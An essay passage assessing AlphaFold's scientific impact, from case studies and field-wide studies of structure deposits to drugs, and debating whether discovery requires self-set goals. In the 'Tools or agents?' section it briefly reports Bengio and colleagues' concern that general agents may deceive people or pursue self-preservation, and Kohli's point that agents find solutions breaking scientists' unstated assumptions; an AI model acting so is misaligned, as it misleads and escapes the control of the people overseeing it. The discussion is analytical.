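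The Nobel committee honoured the method itself. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024) cites Hassabis and Jumper "for protein structure prediction". Heiner Linke, who chaired the committee, said this fulfilled a 50-year-old dream. The announcement describes prediction as a discovery in its own right and mentions applications in research on antibiotic resistance and on enzymes that break down plastic. It does not credit AlphaFold with any particular finding about biology.

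### The frame of the nuclear pore

Biologists spent more than 30 years working out the structure of the nuclear pore complex, the gateway into a cell's nucleus, according to *Proteomics Impact on Cell Biology to Resolve Cell Structure and Function*. In 1993 Rout and Blobel isolated the complex from yeast, along with about 80 proteins, most of them then unknown. Researchers later identified 174 proteins in such samples and concluded that 30 belonged to the pore. They still had to find out how many copies of each protein the pore contained and where each copy was located.

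Electron microscopes could image whole nuclear pores, but not sharply enough to show individual atoms, and crystallographers had determined the structures of only some of the parts. Mosalaganti and colleagues (2022) used AlphaFold to predict the shapes of the human components and some of the contacts between them. They then fitted these predictions into three-dimensional images of human pores, including pores inside intact cells. This gave them a nearly complete model of the pore's frame, called the scaffold, in both a narrow and a wide state.

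Tai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *8 Å structure of the outer rings*, also combined AlphaFold predictions with microscope images to study a frog's nuclear pores. An 8 Å image typically shows a helix as a plain rod, without its amino acids. AlphaFold can predict the missing detail, and the image shows where each predicted piece belongs and whether it fits.

The proteins that line the channel and help control what gets through have no fixed shape, and *Unveiling the complexity* reports that AlphaFold can reveal little about them. Biologists now understand the pore's frame much better than they understand how the pore filters what passes through it.

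### A missing partner in fertilisation

Andrea Pauli's laboratory had shown that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer to be fertilised, but did not know how Bouncer recognises sperm. Deneke and colleagues (2024), including Pauli, used AlphaFold-Multimer to screen for proteins that might bind to sperm proteins already known to matter for fertilisation. The screen identified Tmem81. Hill and Stein note that Tmem81 had no known role in reproduction and no experimentally determined structure.

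AlphaFold predicted that Tmem81 forms a complex with two other sperm proteins, Izumo1 and Spaca6. Researchers then found that male zebrafish and mice need Tmem81 to be fertile. They also showed that the three proteins interact in zebrafish sperm and together create the site where the egg protein Bouncer binds.

Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that AlphaFold can contribute a new idea, because the prediction pointed to a protein that nobody had connected with fertilisation. But some of the candidates from any screen will be wrong. If a laboratory tests 1,000 proteins, one of which is a real partner, and 1% of the others also score highly, it will have about ten false leads besides the true one. The researchers therefore needed the fertility experiments to establish their finding.

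### A receptor that resisted for a decade

Lupas was on the CASP14 assessment team. His laboratory had good X-ray data on a receptor from an archaeon, a kind of single-celled microbe, but had failed for almost ten years to turn the data into a structure. *Applications and prospects of cryo-EM in drug discovery* explains that no known structure was similar enough for molecular replacement, in which crystallographers use a related structure to fill in information that X-ray experiments don't record.

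Lupas made the receptor a target in the 2020 contest. AlphaFold 2's prediction was accurate enough to serve as the missing template. The old experimental data were still needed, but the template made it possible to determine the structure from them. A badly wrong template would not have fitted the data, so this step also tested the prediction.

### Do experimenters still solve as many structures?

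Success stories cannot show how often AlphaFold helps, so economists and other researchers have looked at whole fields. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures deposited in the PDB from 2017 to early 2024, leaving out near-duplicates and proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19. The rate of deposits stayed level or rose slightly after July 2021, whereas it should have fallen if predictions were replacing experiments. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate.

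More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. They also did not move noticeably towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, since the average confidence score for the proteins they studied fell by only about one point out of 100.

One explanation is that experiments still provide things that predictions lack, such as greater accuracy or a view of the protein with a particular drug attached. Another is that structural biologists prefer to continue the work they trained for, even where it has lost some of its value. Hill and Stein think the steady publication of this work in good journals is some evidence against the second explanation, though journal editors and referees may share the preference.

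Laboratories did change how they worked. Hill and Stein grouped crystal structures by how much of their sequence matched the closest protein already in the PDB, and checked how often laboratories used molecular replacement.

| Match with the closest known structure | Used molecular replacement before AlphaFold | Increase afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Just under 50% | 21 percentage points |
| Up to 33% | Over 70% | 12 percentage points |
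| Above 33% | About 90% | 5 to 7 percentage points |

The increase was largest for the proteins that had lacked a template, as one would expect if AlphaFold caused it. The records of individual structures also support this explanation. By the end of the period, laboratories were routinely starting from an AlphaFold prediction, as Lupas had with his receptor. Those that reported their starting model used a prediction for more than half of the structures without a close relative, compared with about 10% of the others.

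Ampudia Vicente and Richardson reported a larger effect on output, with researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitting experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than those doing ordinary structural biology. This need not contradict the flat total. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024. If AlphaFold had raised the output of everyone behind those papers by 45%, the total would be only about 7% higher than without it. Part of the difference probably has another cause, since productive laboratories may be quicker to adopt new tools.

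### Do they solve different ones?

Findings differ on whether AlphaFold has led experimenters to study less familiar proteins. Sun and colleagues divided the archive's proteins into groups with similar sequences and called a structure novel if nobody had worked on its group before, allowing for a one-year lag. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The fall stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins whose structures it predicts with confidence.

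Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025 and calculated AlphaFold's coverage of each one, defined as the share of residues with a pLDDT of at least 70. They then tested whether experimental activity after 2021 changed more for well-covered proteins, adjusting for factors such as a protein's length, its links to disease and how much attention it had received before.

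| Outcome after 2021 | Full coverage compared with none | Top quarter compared with bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|
| All structures | 41% higher | 14% higher |
| Further structures of proteins already in the PDB | 64% higher | 21% higher |

The comparison between quarters is safer because few proteins have almost no coverage. Both comparisons are about how work is distributed among proteins, so the 41% does not mean laboratories produced 41% more structures overall.

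First structures of unsolved proteins did not become more common with better coverage. They were an estimated 31% less common at full coverage, but Mohnen and Gans treat this estimate with caution because part of the decline had begun before AlphaFold 2. The first structures that laboratories produced tended to be of proteins close to ones already solved. New shapes of known proteins and structures with biologically relevant small molecules became more common, while new folds and the first structures in a sequence family became rarer.

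That pattern fits what AlphaFold 2 can do. It usually predicts a single shape with nothing bound to it, so a laboratory can start from that shape and focus on what the prediction leaves out. Mohnen and Gans also worry that later systems, which will train on today's experiments, may learn less about unfamiliar proteins from an archive that grows mostly around known ones.

Different definitions explain some of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues compared the share of all projects that were novel with its past trend, whereas Mohnen and Gans compared proteins with each other. A field could explore more overall even if the best-predicted proteins gained least. But this doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Sun and colleagues saw the change mainly among confidently predicted proteins, the group in which Mohnen and Gans found no rise in first structures.

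Each method also has a weakness. Sun and colleagues had to assume that the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line. Mohnen and Gans depend heavily on their adjustments, because in the raw data total deposits rose most for proteins with the lowest coverage. They attribute this to better electron microscopes, which made it easier to study large proteins and membrane proteins that AlphaFold happens to cover less well.

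Two other results split the same way. Hill and Stein cite Qian (2026), who found that structural biologists were moving away from very well predicted proteins in comparisons within narrow classes. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, however, found that people who build on AlphaFold 2 deposit more unusual structures. There is good evidence that AlphaFold helps scientists who work on unfamiliar proteins, but it is still unclear whether it has led more scientists to work on them.

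Sun and colleagues also checked whether AlphaFold users produce worse structures. On average, the users' models fitted the X-ray data less well, but the difference disappeared among structures based on data of equal quality. AlphaFold users seem to work on harder cases and solve them about as well as other researchers do.

### Research on proteins that had no structure

Far more biologists use structures than determine them. To see whether AlphaFold changed what these biologists study, Hill and Stein took 546,646 well-documented proteins, of which about 8% had an experimental structure before July 2021. For those, a prediction added little. For the rest, it was often the first structural information anyone had. Hill and Stein left out papers that report structures and compared how the number of other papers changed in the two groups:

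$$\text{relative change} = \frac{U_{\text{after}}/U_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{after}}/S_{\text{before}}} - 1$$

Here $U$ is the number of papers on previously unsolved proteins and $S$ is the number on solved ones. In an invented example, if $U$ rose from 100 to 110 while $S$ fell from 1,000 to 900, the relative change would be 1.1/0.9 − 1, or about 22%.

The real figure was between 16% and 25%, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers that discuss several proteins, and it reached 35% to 40% by 2024. As the example shows, part of such an increase can come from researchers losing interest in the solved group. The increase also started from a low base, because solved proteins had previously attracted at least nine times as many papers each as unsolved ones. When Hill and Stein counted a protein as solved if even a distant relative had a structure, the effect shrank to between 7% and 17%.

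The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021, which makes a coincidence less likely. Papers on previously unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold in 2024. But only about 2% of all the papers cited it, so either many biologists used the database without citing it or something else contributed to the shift.

Sun and colleagues found a similar change with a different method. They used a language model to pick out papers that probably relied on structural information, and compared them with other papers about genes. By 2025 the share that dealt with genes lacking an experimental structure was about 5 percentage points higher than expected from the earlier trend. Research on neglected human genes also increased. This is the firmest of the field-wide results because two very different methods produced it. AlphaFold seems to have led biologists to study proteins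 they knew little about, though it is unclear whether it did the same for the people who determine structures.

### Patents and clinical articles

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson of the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, followed AlphaFold's influence into patents and clinical research. The lab's *Impacts of AI in Science* states that Google DeepMind supported the study and that the lab kept full control of the method, analysis and report.

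The study compared papers, individual researchers and laboratories that built on AlphaFold 2 with a baseline of ordinary structural biology. It also compared three other groups with that baseline: work that built on other leading AI methods for protein prediction, on leading prediction methods without AI, and on other major advances in structural biology. These three groups are the study's most useful feature, because work that builds on any important advance tends to do well, and the baseline alone couldn't show whether AlphaFold 2 had a larger effect than other advances.

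| Outcome, compared with ordinary structural biology | Papers | Researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of publications | Does not apply | 2.5% higher | 5.1% higher (borderline) |
| Citations | 28.9% higher | 8% higher | 10.4% higher |
| Research on disease | No more likely | 9.3% more likely | 5.0% more likely |
| Citations in clinical articles | Almost twice as likely | No clear difference | No clear difference |

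Patents were also 23% to 34% more likely to cite work that built on AlphaFold 2, but the other leading advances had similar effects. The result for clinical citations of papers was stronger, since the other prediction methods had only a little over half the increase. However, this advantage disappeared when researchers or laboratories were compared instead of papers. DeepMind repeats in its review that clinical articles are twice as likely to cite AlphaFold-linked papers, without giving the results for researchers and laboratories.

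As of March 2025, only 267 clinical publications and 607 patents had been linked directly to AlphaFold 2. Patent counts also exclude work that companies keep secret. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers with similar earlier careers, but they say they cannot establish cause and effect because well-funded or ambitious groups may be more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

*AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?* (Richardson, 2026) describes AlphaFold 2's effect on applied innovation as "moderate and mixed". Richardson suggests that five years may be too short to see a larger effect, and that AlphaFold 2 covers only a narrow part of the work needed to develop a product. He also advises caution with the word "revolution".

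### How close are medicines?

No approved medicine is known to have depended on AlphaFold. Hill and Stein wrote in April 2026 that it was too early to expect new drugs on the market, or even in clinical trials. DeepMind's five-year review lists no drug in trials. Its main medical example is apoB100, the central protein of "bad" cholesterol, whose cage-like shape AlphaFold 2 helped to reveal. Knowing the shape may help chemists design drugs against heart disease. The review also mentions Isomorphic Labs, whose published results for its drug design engine are so far better for predicting structures than for treating patients.

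Part of the reason is that developing a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years. Researchers must show that a protein matters in a disease, find a molecule that binds it, improve that molecule, test it in animals and then run trials in people. Saquinavir, the first approved drug to block HIV's protease, an enzyme the virus needs to multiply, reached the market in 1995, six years after crystallographers first reported the enzyme's structure. Hill and Stein call that pace highly unusual and attribute it to the urgency of the AIDS epidemic. AlphaFold's first public predictions were only five years old in 2026.

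Some projects have completed the early steps of drug discovery. Ren and colleagues (2023) studied CDK20, a protein that is a possible drug target in liver cancer and had no experimental structure. They used AlphaFold's predicted structure to find a small molecule that binds to the protein. Such molecules give chemists a starting point, but most never become drugs.

If AlphaFold were opening up many new drug targets, the first sign should be more tests of whether small molecules bind to them. Hill and Stein searched ChEMBL, a public database of such tests, and found no significant increase for previously unsolved proteins relative to solved ones. The estimate is imprecise because only 1% of the proteins in their sample had any such tests and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

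It seems unlikely that experimenters had already solved the structures of all the promising targets. A US National Institutes of Health programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. Hill and Stein think a more plausible obstacle is that biologists know too little about the unsolved proteins. Companies want evidence that a protein plays a part in a disease before they test molecules against it, and a structure alone does not provide that. Papers connecting such proteins with disease have increased sharply since 2023, so that evidence may be coming.

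Accuracy matters too, since docking programs can do much worse with AlphaFold 2's structures than with experimental ones. Henderson writes in *AlphaFold in drug discovery* that whether a prediction is reliable enough for a decision in chemistry depends heavily on the target and the question. Even with a perfect structure, a drug would still need animal tests and clinical trials, which take up much of the time between a promising molecule and a medicine.

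## Does its success show that discovery can do without self-set goals?

AlphaFold shows that a system can make discoveries without choosing its own goals, if a correct prediction counts as a discovery even when nobody can explain it. People with their own goals were involved at every stage, so its success is not evidence that science could do without self-set goals altogether. Whether AlphaFold counts as open-ended depends on which of its products is considered.

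### The two inequalities

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness in terms of a system that produces things one after another and an observer who tries to predict them. They call these things artifacts, a word that covers designs, academic papers and strategies for a game. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing only the first $t$. The system is novel if

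$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, then for every artifact still to come there is a later one that is even harder to predict. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

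so that seeing more of the earlier artifacts always makes a later one easier to predict. An open-ended system satisfies both conditions. Some invented errors show the pattern:

| Artifacts seen so far | Error on the 2nd | Error on the 3rd | Error on the 4th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | – | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | – | – | 5 |

The errors grow along each row, which is novelty, and shrink down each column, which is learnability. Television static is not novel, because once a viewer has learned that it is random noise, later moments are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

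Neither inequality includes a term for goals, so a system can satisfy both while pursuing a single goal that someone else chose, as AlphaGo does. Hughes and colleagues treat its successive strategies during training as the artifacts and human Go experts as the observers. Their main text does not discuss AlphaFold, for which there are at least three reasonable choices of artifact.

### Applying the definition to AlphaFold

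The predicted structures are the obvious outputs to test for novelty and learnability. Suppose the observer is a program that receives each protein's sequence and guesses what structure AlphaFold will predict for it. If the proteins come in random order, an observer that has stopped learning will on average be as wrong about the hundred-millionth structure as about the millionth. Novelty requires the average error to be larger for some later structure, so the structures are not novel. They are learnable, because the observer improves with more examples, much as DeepMind's final network learned from the predictions of an earlier one.

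The order of the proteins matters, though. If somebody sorted the database from the most familiar proteins to the strangest, the errors would tend to rise along each row, and the structures would seem novel until the list ran out. The apparent open-endedness would then come partly from whoever sorted the list. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about a person who reads ever more complex Wikipedia articles and finds them open-ended until their memory fills up.

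AlphaFold's closest equivalent to AlphaGo's strategies is its checkpoints, the copies of the network saved during training. An observer who knew only the early checkpoints would find some of the later ones surprising. For example, when Ahdritz and colleagues retrained the architecture, it learned to predict short stretches of protein accurately well before it could do so for whole proteins. But training moved AlphaFold towards a fixed set of answers and ended after about 11 days. At best, this is finite open-endedness, the term Hughes and colleagues apply to the simulated-world agent AdA.

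If an observer already knows the experimental structures and expects the network to reproduce them, the observer's errors even tend to shrink rather than grow as the network improves. In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle who knows the perfect strategy for Go and therefore never finds AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, novel. Nobody has such knowledge of Go, but AlphaFold's trainers had the structure of every protein in the experimental training set. AlphaGo also played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. AlphaFold came closest to that in its one round of self-distillation.

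The third choice is the series of versions people built: the first AlphaFold, AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold-Multimer, AlphaFold 3 and perhaps Isomorphic Labs' IsoDDE. Someone who knew only the first version could hardly have guessed the design of the second, but knowing AlphaFold 2 makes AlphaFold 3 easier to understand, because both use triangle updates. Hughes and colleagues give a very similar example, in which the system is a research laboratory, the artifacts are its papers, and the observer is a student at another laboratory. But five versions are too few to establish that the surprises will continue, and this choice makes the research team part of the system.

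| Artifacts | Observer | Novel? | Learnable? | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted structures, in random order | A program that can learn AlphaFold's mapping | No | Yes | No |
| Checkpoints during training | Someone who does not know the true structures | For some days at most | Probably | Briefly at best |
| Successive versions | A researcher at another laboratory | So far | Yes | So far, but the system includes people |

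AlphaFold's success shows that discovery can do without self-set goals only when the system includes people who set goals. AlphaGo is evidence against the idea that the goals made the difference, because people fixed its goal too, yet its training was more open-ended than AlphaFold's. AlphaFold lacked an opponent or environment that kept changing as it learned, and it could have had one without choosing its own goals.

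Whether a system meets the definition also depends on when one observes it. A copy of AlphaGo that no longer learns has a fixed strategy, so an observer with enough memory could eventually learn to predict it. That copy would fail for the same reason as AlphaFold's structures. Neither failure settles whether a system has discovered anything, because the definition requires continuing surprises, and a single great discovery would not meet it.

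### Who made the discovery?

The case for AlphaFold is that it produced correct structures that nobody had known, that biologists found useful, and that no person or laboratory could have produced in such numbers. If even one of these structures counts as a discovery, then a system can make a discovery without setting its own goals. AlphaFold's failures with shape-changing proteins do not affect this argument, because one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that discovery requires self-set goals.

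A fixed goal may even have helped. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system in a domain as broad as all proteins could spend its time on useless ones unless people found a way to direct it. AlphaFold avoided this problem because its users decide which proteins matter to them.

The case against rests on what people did before and after the prediction. They noticed that sequence determines structure, spent half a century and billions of dollars filling the PDB, and turned the problem into a contest with a score. In the fertilisation study, they also chose what to screen for and did the experiments that established the role of the sperm protein Tmem81. On this view AlphaFold is an instrument, and its users get the credit for the discovery, just as Galileo, rather than his telescope, gets the credit for discovering Jupiter's moons. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme,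 uses the same comparison in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) and describes current AI systems as powerful tools in the hands of scientists.

AlphaFold does more than a telescope does. Light from Jupiter's moons passed through Galileo's telescope, but AlphaFold received no measurement of Tmem81's shape and had to infer it from sequences. It was more like a doctoral student who works on a supervisor's problem with other people's data. Universities regularly credit such students with discoveries, so working towards somebody else's goal cannot be enough to disqualify AlphaFold. However, a good student would notice an unexpected result, and AlphaFold did not flag its apparently new folds.

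Much of the disagreement is about whether "discovery" means answering a question or the whole research process, including choosing the question. AlphaFold is good evidence that answering a question does not require self-set goals. It cannot show that a whole research programme could run without them, because nobody has tried to produce anything like AlphaFold without people choosing what to work on.

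Choosing protein structure as a problem was a human achievement that needed no AI. AlphaFold exceeded what any person or group could do by predicting structures quickly and in huge numbers, and people had set that goal for it. Nothing in this history suggests that AlphaFold would have predicted structures better if it had chosen the task itself.

Someone who thinks superhuman innovation needs self-set goals could reply that innovation includes finding better problems than people do, which AlphaFold never attempted. But this makes the claim close to true by definition, because a system that is better than people at choosing problems has to choose problems. The claim is more interesting if it means that a system that chooses its own problems would also find better answers, and AlphaFold is evidence against that, at least for protein structure.

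### Does a discovery need an explanation?

AlphaFold gives a structure but no reason why the chain takes that shape. Kohli writes that science has always aimed to understand as well as predict, and he expects AI to offer insights that people may struggle to understand. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how much a prediction is worth without an explanation.

Stephen Toulmin took the stricter view in *Foresight and Understanding* (1961). Babylonian astronomers could forecast lunar eclipses by arithmetic, but in his view they did not understand them, and understanding is the central aim of science. The physicist David Deutsch, whose account of knowledge Hughes and colleagues draw on, made a related argument in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). He imagined an oracle that correctly predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Engineers could ask it whether their spaceship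 would fly, but they would still have to design the spaceship. AlphaFold is a narrow and fallible version of this oracle. It can predict a protein's shape, but a person or another program has to propose the protein.

Bas van Fraassen took a more permissive view in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argued that science aims at theories that fit everything people can observe, and that explaining things is a practical use of those theories, not a requirement for accepting them. A missing explanation would therefore not count against AlphaFold. Van Fraassen might have a different reservation. Because he classes atoms as unobservable, he could accept that a predicted structure fits the X-ray data without believing that the atoms are where the prediction puts them.

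In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede argued that it need not matter if nobody understands how a neural network reached a result, as long as the result only guides scientists towards a finding they then justify in some other way. Tmem81 fits this description well, but most of the 200 million structures do not, because nobody will ever check them by experiment. Their justification has to come from AlphaFold's record on similar proteins and from its confidence scores.

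Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that scientists can gain understanding from a model whose workings they do not know if they have enough evidence connecting it to the phenomenon. CASP and later checks provide a great deal of such evidence for AlphaFold's predictions of ordinary single proteins, even when a particular structure is unchecked. There is much less for fold-switching proteins and unfamiliar drugs, so a prediction about one of those is closer to a suggestion than a discovery.

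The history of structural biology supports the permissive view. Max Perutz and John Kendrew won the 1962 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for determining the structures of haemoglobin and myoglobin. They could not explain why the chains folded as they did, but few would deny that they had made a discovery. A structure can also explain other facts, such as why an enzyme acts on one molecule and ignores a similar one. A correct and well-supported AlphaFold structure can therefore be a discovery, even though there is still no theory of folding.

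In 1962, the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn distinguished discoveries that theory had predicted, such as the elements that filled gaps in the periodic table, from those that took scientists by surprise, such as oxygen and X-rays. For the surprises, somebody had to recognise that there was something new and work out what it was. AlphaFold's structures resemble the missing elements, because biologists already knew that most proteins had a structure to find. The case therefore offers little evidence about discoveries like X-rays, for which the ability to change one's goal after an odd result is probably much more important.

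### Tools or agents?

People who disagree about what kind of AI to build can each find support in AlphaFold. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues worry that general agents trained by current methods may deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. They propose instead a system called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions but would not act in the world to reach goals. Researchers could use it to speed up science and to guard against dangerous agents.

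AlphaFold shows that a predictor without goals can be extremely valuable to science, which is part of what the Scientist AI proposal needs. But Scientist AI would also have to work across many fields and produce explanations, and AlphaFold does neither. Scientist AI would need new evidence too, so someone would have to decide which experiments to run. A system without goals could estimate how informative each experiment would be and leave the decision to people. People would still set the goals, though a laboratory that always accepted the top suggestion would in practice have handed much of the choice to the system.

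Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, objects to combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Of these, AlphaFold has only high intelligence, and Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* lists it as narrow AI in the chapter "What are AGI and superintelligence?" The "tool AI" he favours can also include general-purpose systems about as capable as people, so long as people have guaranteed control over them. In the chapter "Engineering the future", he recommends blocking uncontrollable general AI while building many other kinds.

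AlphaFold is a good example for Aguirre because its benefits did not require autonomy. It cannot show how much people would give up by building only tools, because that depends on how many other problems suit such tools as well as protein structure prediction did.

Kohli expects science to move toward agents that are more general than specialist models for tasks like protein prediction and "capable of open-ended exploration". He uses "open-ended" more loosely than Hughes and colleagues, without a test of novelty or learnability. His main example, Google's Co-Scientist, searches the literature and proposes hypotheses and experiments, but he says people define the goals that guide it. He thinks later systems will identify important questions that no one has yet thought to ask.

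Edward Hughes, the first author of the 2024 paper, went further at a conference a year later. According to Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), he argued that AI should define problems as well as solve them, and that asking the right questions may now be harder than answering them. He proposed systems that would put forward testable theories and write the experiments to test them. This is closer to a claim about self-set goals than anything in the paper, but he is not reported as saying that every discovery needs them. The source is an investor's summary of his talk, and it may state his position more strongly than he did.

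Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects general agents to matter more than tools. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that we should think of AI as a virtual biologist that does everything human biologists do, including designing and running experiments, and not just as a way to analyse data. He may well be right about total impact, because predicting structures is a small part of biology. But his claim is about breadth and agency, and it doesn't imply that AI must set its own goals, since a virtual biologist could work only on questions that people assigned.

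### DeepMind's turn to agents in 2026

John Jumper announced in June 2026 that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). In July the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, most of the original authors had moved to other work, including Google's Gemini language models, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Others had joined Isomorphic Labs, and nearly a quarter of DeepMind's full-time authors had left the company. Two of those who left, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, were following Jumper to Anthropic.

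Kohli told the Financial Times that for nine years DeepMind had built its strategy around grand challenges, with "a concrete goal every project is focused on", and that the strategy had "evolved". DeepMind now also builds Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving to co-found Discovery Loop, a company with the similar aim of automating research in machine learning, science and engineering.

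These decisions are weak evidence about what discovery requires. DeepMind told Engadget that many of AlphaFold's researchers still work on science and technology at Google and Isomorphic Labs (*Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team*, 2026). Money may also have played a part. Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue (Scientific American, *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*). A company spokesperson said that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, so the breakup was more gradual than the headlines suggested.

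Most outside researchers thought the project had finished its job. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" asked Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard whose group did some of the research that led to AlphaFold. John Moult, the CASP co-founder, imagined DeepMind asking, "What's the next mission?" AlphaFold could not have asked that question. It will keep predicting structures as long as people send it sequences, so people had to decide that the main problem was largely solved and that other problems now deserved the effort.

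The new agents do not choose their own goals either. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) defines an agent as a system based on a language model that is "given a goal and the tools to pursue it". In its leading example, the microbiologist José Penadés asked Co-Scientist how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, a problem his laboratory had worked on for most of a decade. Within two days, the system returned five possible explanations. The one it ranked first was the team's unpublished answer, that the bacteria pick up tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. Penadés had chosen the question, and his team had the evidence that the answer was right.

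Another example is a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and stimulated liver cells to regenerate. Five drugs are too few for a reliable comparison, and DeepMind naturally publicises its successes. Still, Co-Scientist seems to have chosen better drugs than the expert who set its goal.

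Agents add the ability to choose intermediate goals. They can break a problem into steps, decide which tools to call and change course after an error. AlphaFold's designers made such choices themselves, for instance when they kept the lower-scoring hybrid network of 2018. An agent that could make such decisions well would take over some of the self-directed work behind AlphaFold, even if a person had told it to predict protein structures.

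The line between given and self-set goals becomes less clear as instructions become vaguer. A scientist who asks an agent for a protein's structure has chosen nearly the whole problem, while one who asks for an important discovery about ageing has left almost all the choices to the agent. Success on the second request would be much better evidence about the value of choosing goals than AlphaFold's success is.

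### Why was a fixed goal enough here?

Kohli thinks protein structure suited AI for much the same reasons Hassabis gave in his Nobel lecture: many possible answers, a clear measure of success and plenty of data. AlphaFold's history suggests some further conditions. Anfinsen's work had given biologists good reason to think that a protein's structure depended mainly on its sequence. The score was close to what users wanted, since biologists could usually use a prediction that matched an experiment. And for most new proteins, databases already held related sequences that provided evidence about the structure.

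AlphaFold is weaker where some of these conditions are missing, which offers a rough check on the list. There is no agreed score for predicting proteins that change shape, and drugs lack evolutionary evidence and enough varied examples. Both problems differ from predicting single structures in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Kohli describes another difficulty, which he calls a specification problem. As agents become more powerful, they tend to find solutions that break the scientists' unstated assumptions, so people have to state their problems very precisely. AlphaFold largely avoided this because people gave it a precise goal, matching hidden experimental structures, which is hard to meet except by predicting those structures correctly.

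There seems to be no count of how many scientific problems share these conditions. Some of DeepMind's other projects show how widely they vary:

| Problem | What scores an answer | Where the evidence comes from | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable materials (GNoME) | Calculated stability | About 48,000 known stable materials, and quantum chemistry | Whether anyone can make the material or use it |
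| Formal mathematics (AlphaProof) | Lean, a program that checks proofs | Millions of problems, most of them translated by AI | Whether the theorem is worth proving |
| Algorithms (AlphaEvolve) | A program that people supply | Testing each new candidate | Whether the problem is worth solving |
| Reversing the ageing of cells | Slow laboratory experiments | Published research | How to tell quickly whether an idea works |

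Results in mathematics and computer science show that a large archive is not always necessary. AlphaEvolve generates algorithms, keeps those that score best and builds new ones from them. Kohli reports that on more than fifty open problems, it matched the best known solution in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%, or about ten. According to Google DeepMind, its system Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a week in February 2026. People posed all of these problems, and the systems could easily check their own attempts.

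The materials example is less clear-cut. GNoME proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 would be stable. Kohli equates this with 800 years of scientific progress, but he also says laboratories still have to make and test the most promising candidates. A stable material may be useless, so the stability score measures only part of what people want, whereas a predicted protein structure is closer to the finished product.

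Problems that depend on slow experiments are much harder to fit to this model. Google DeepMind argues that agents have made ideas easy to generate, while testing them remains expensive. Automated laboratories may help, but cells still take time to grow. A laboratory running 100 experiments a week would need about 190 years to run a million. AlphaFold could compare its predictions with known answers as fast as its processors allowed, because biologists had already done the experiments.

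People can make more problems suitable by creating the missing conditions, as they did when they built the PDB and CASP. DeepMind's researchers have worked with experts to identify which new datasets would most help fusion research, and the company asks whether agents could soon do such surveys themselves. An agent that decided which data a field should collect would be helping to choose the field's problems, which is much closer to setting goals than anything AlphaFold does.

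AlphaFold's success is a poor guide to how often a fixed goal will be enough, because DeepMind chose the problem partly for these advantages. Kohli says his team looks for "root node" problems, whose solutions would open up many others and which scientists do not expect to solve by traditional methods within a decade. Many important questions may meet that standard but lack a usable score. For those questions, someone has to decide what would count as a good answer before a system like AlphaFold can train on them.
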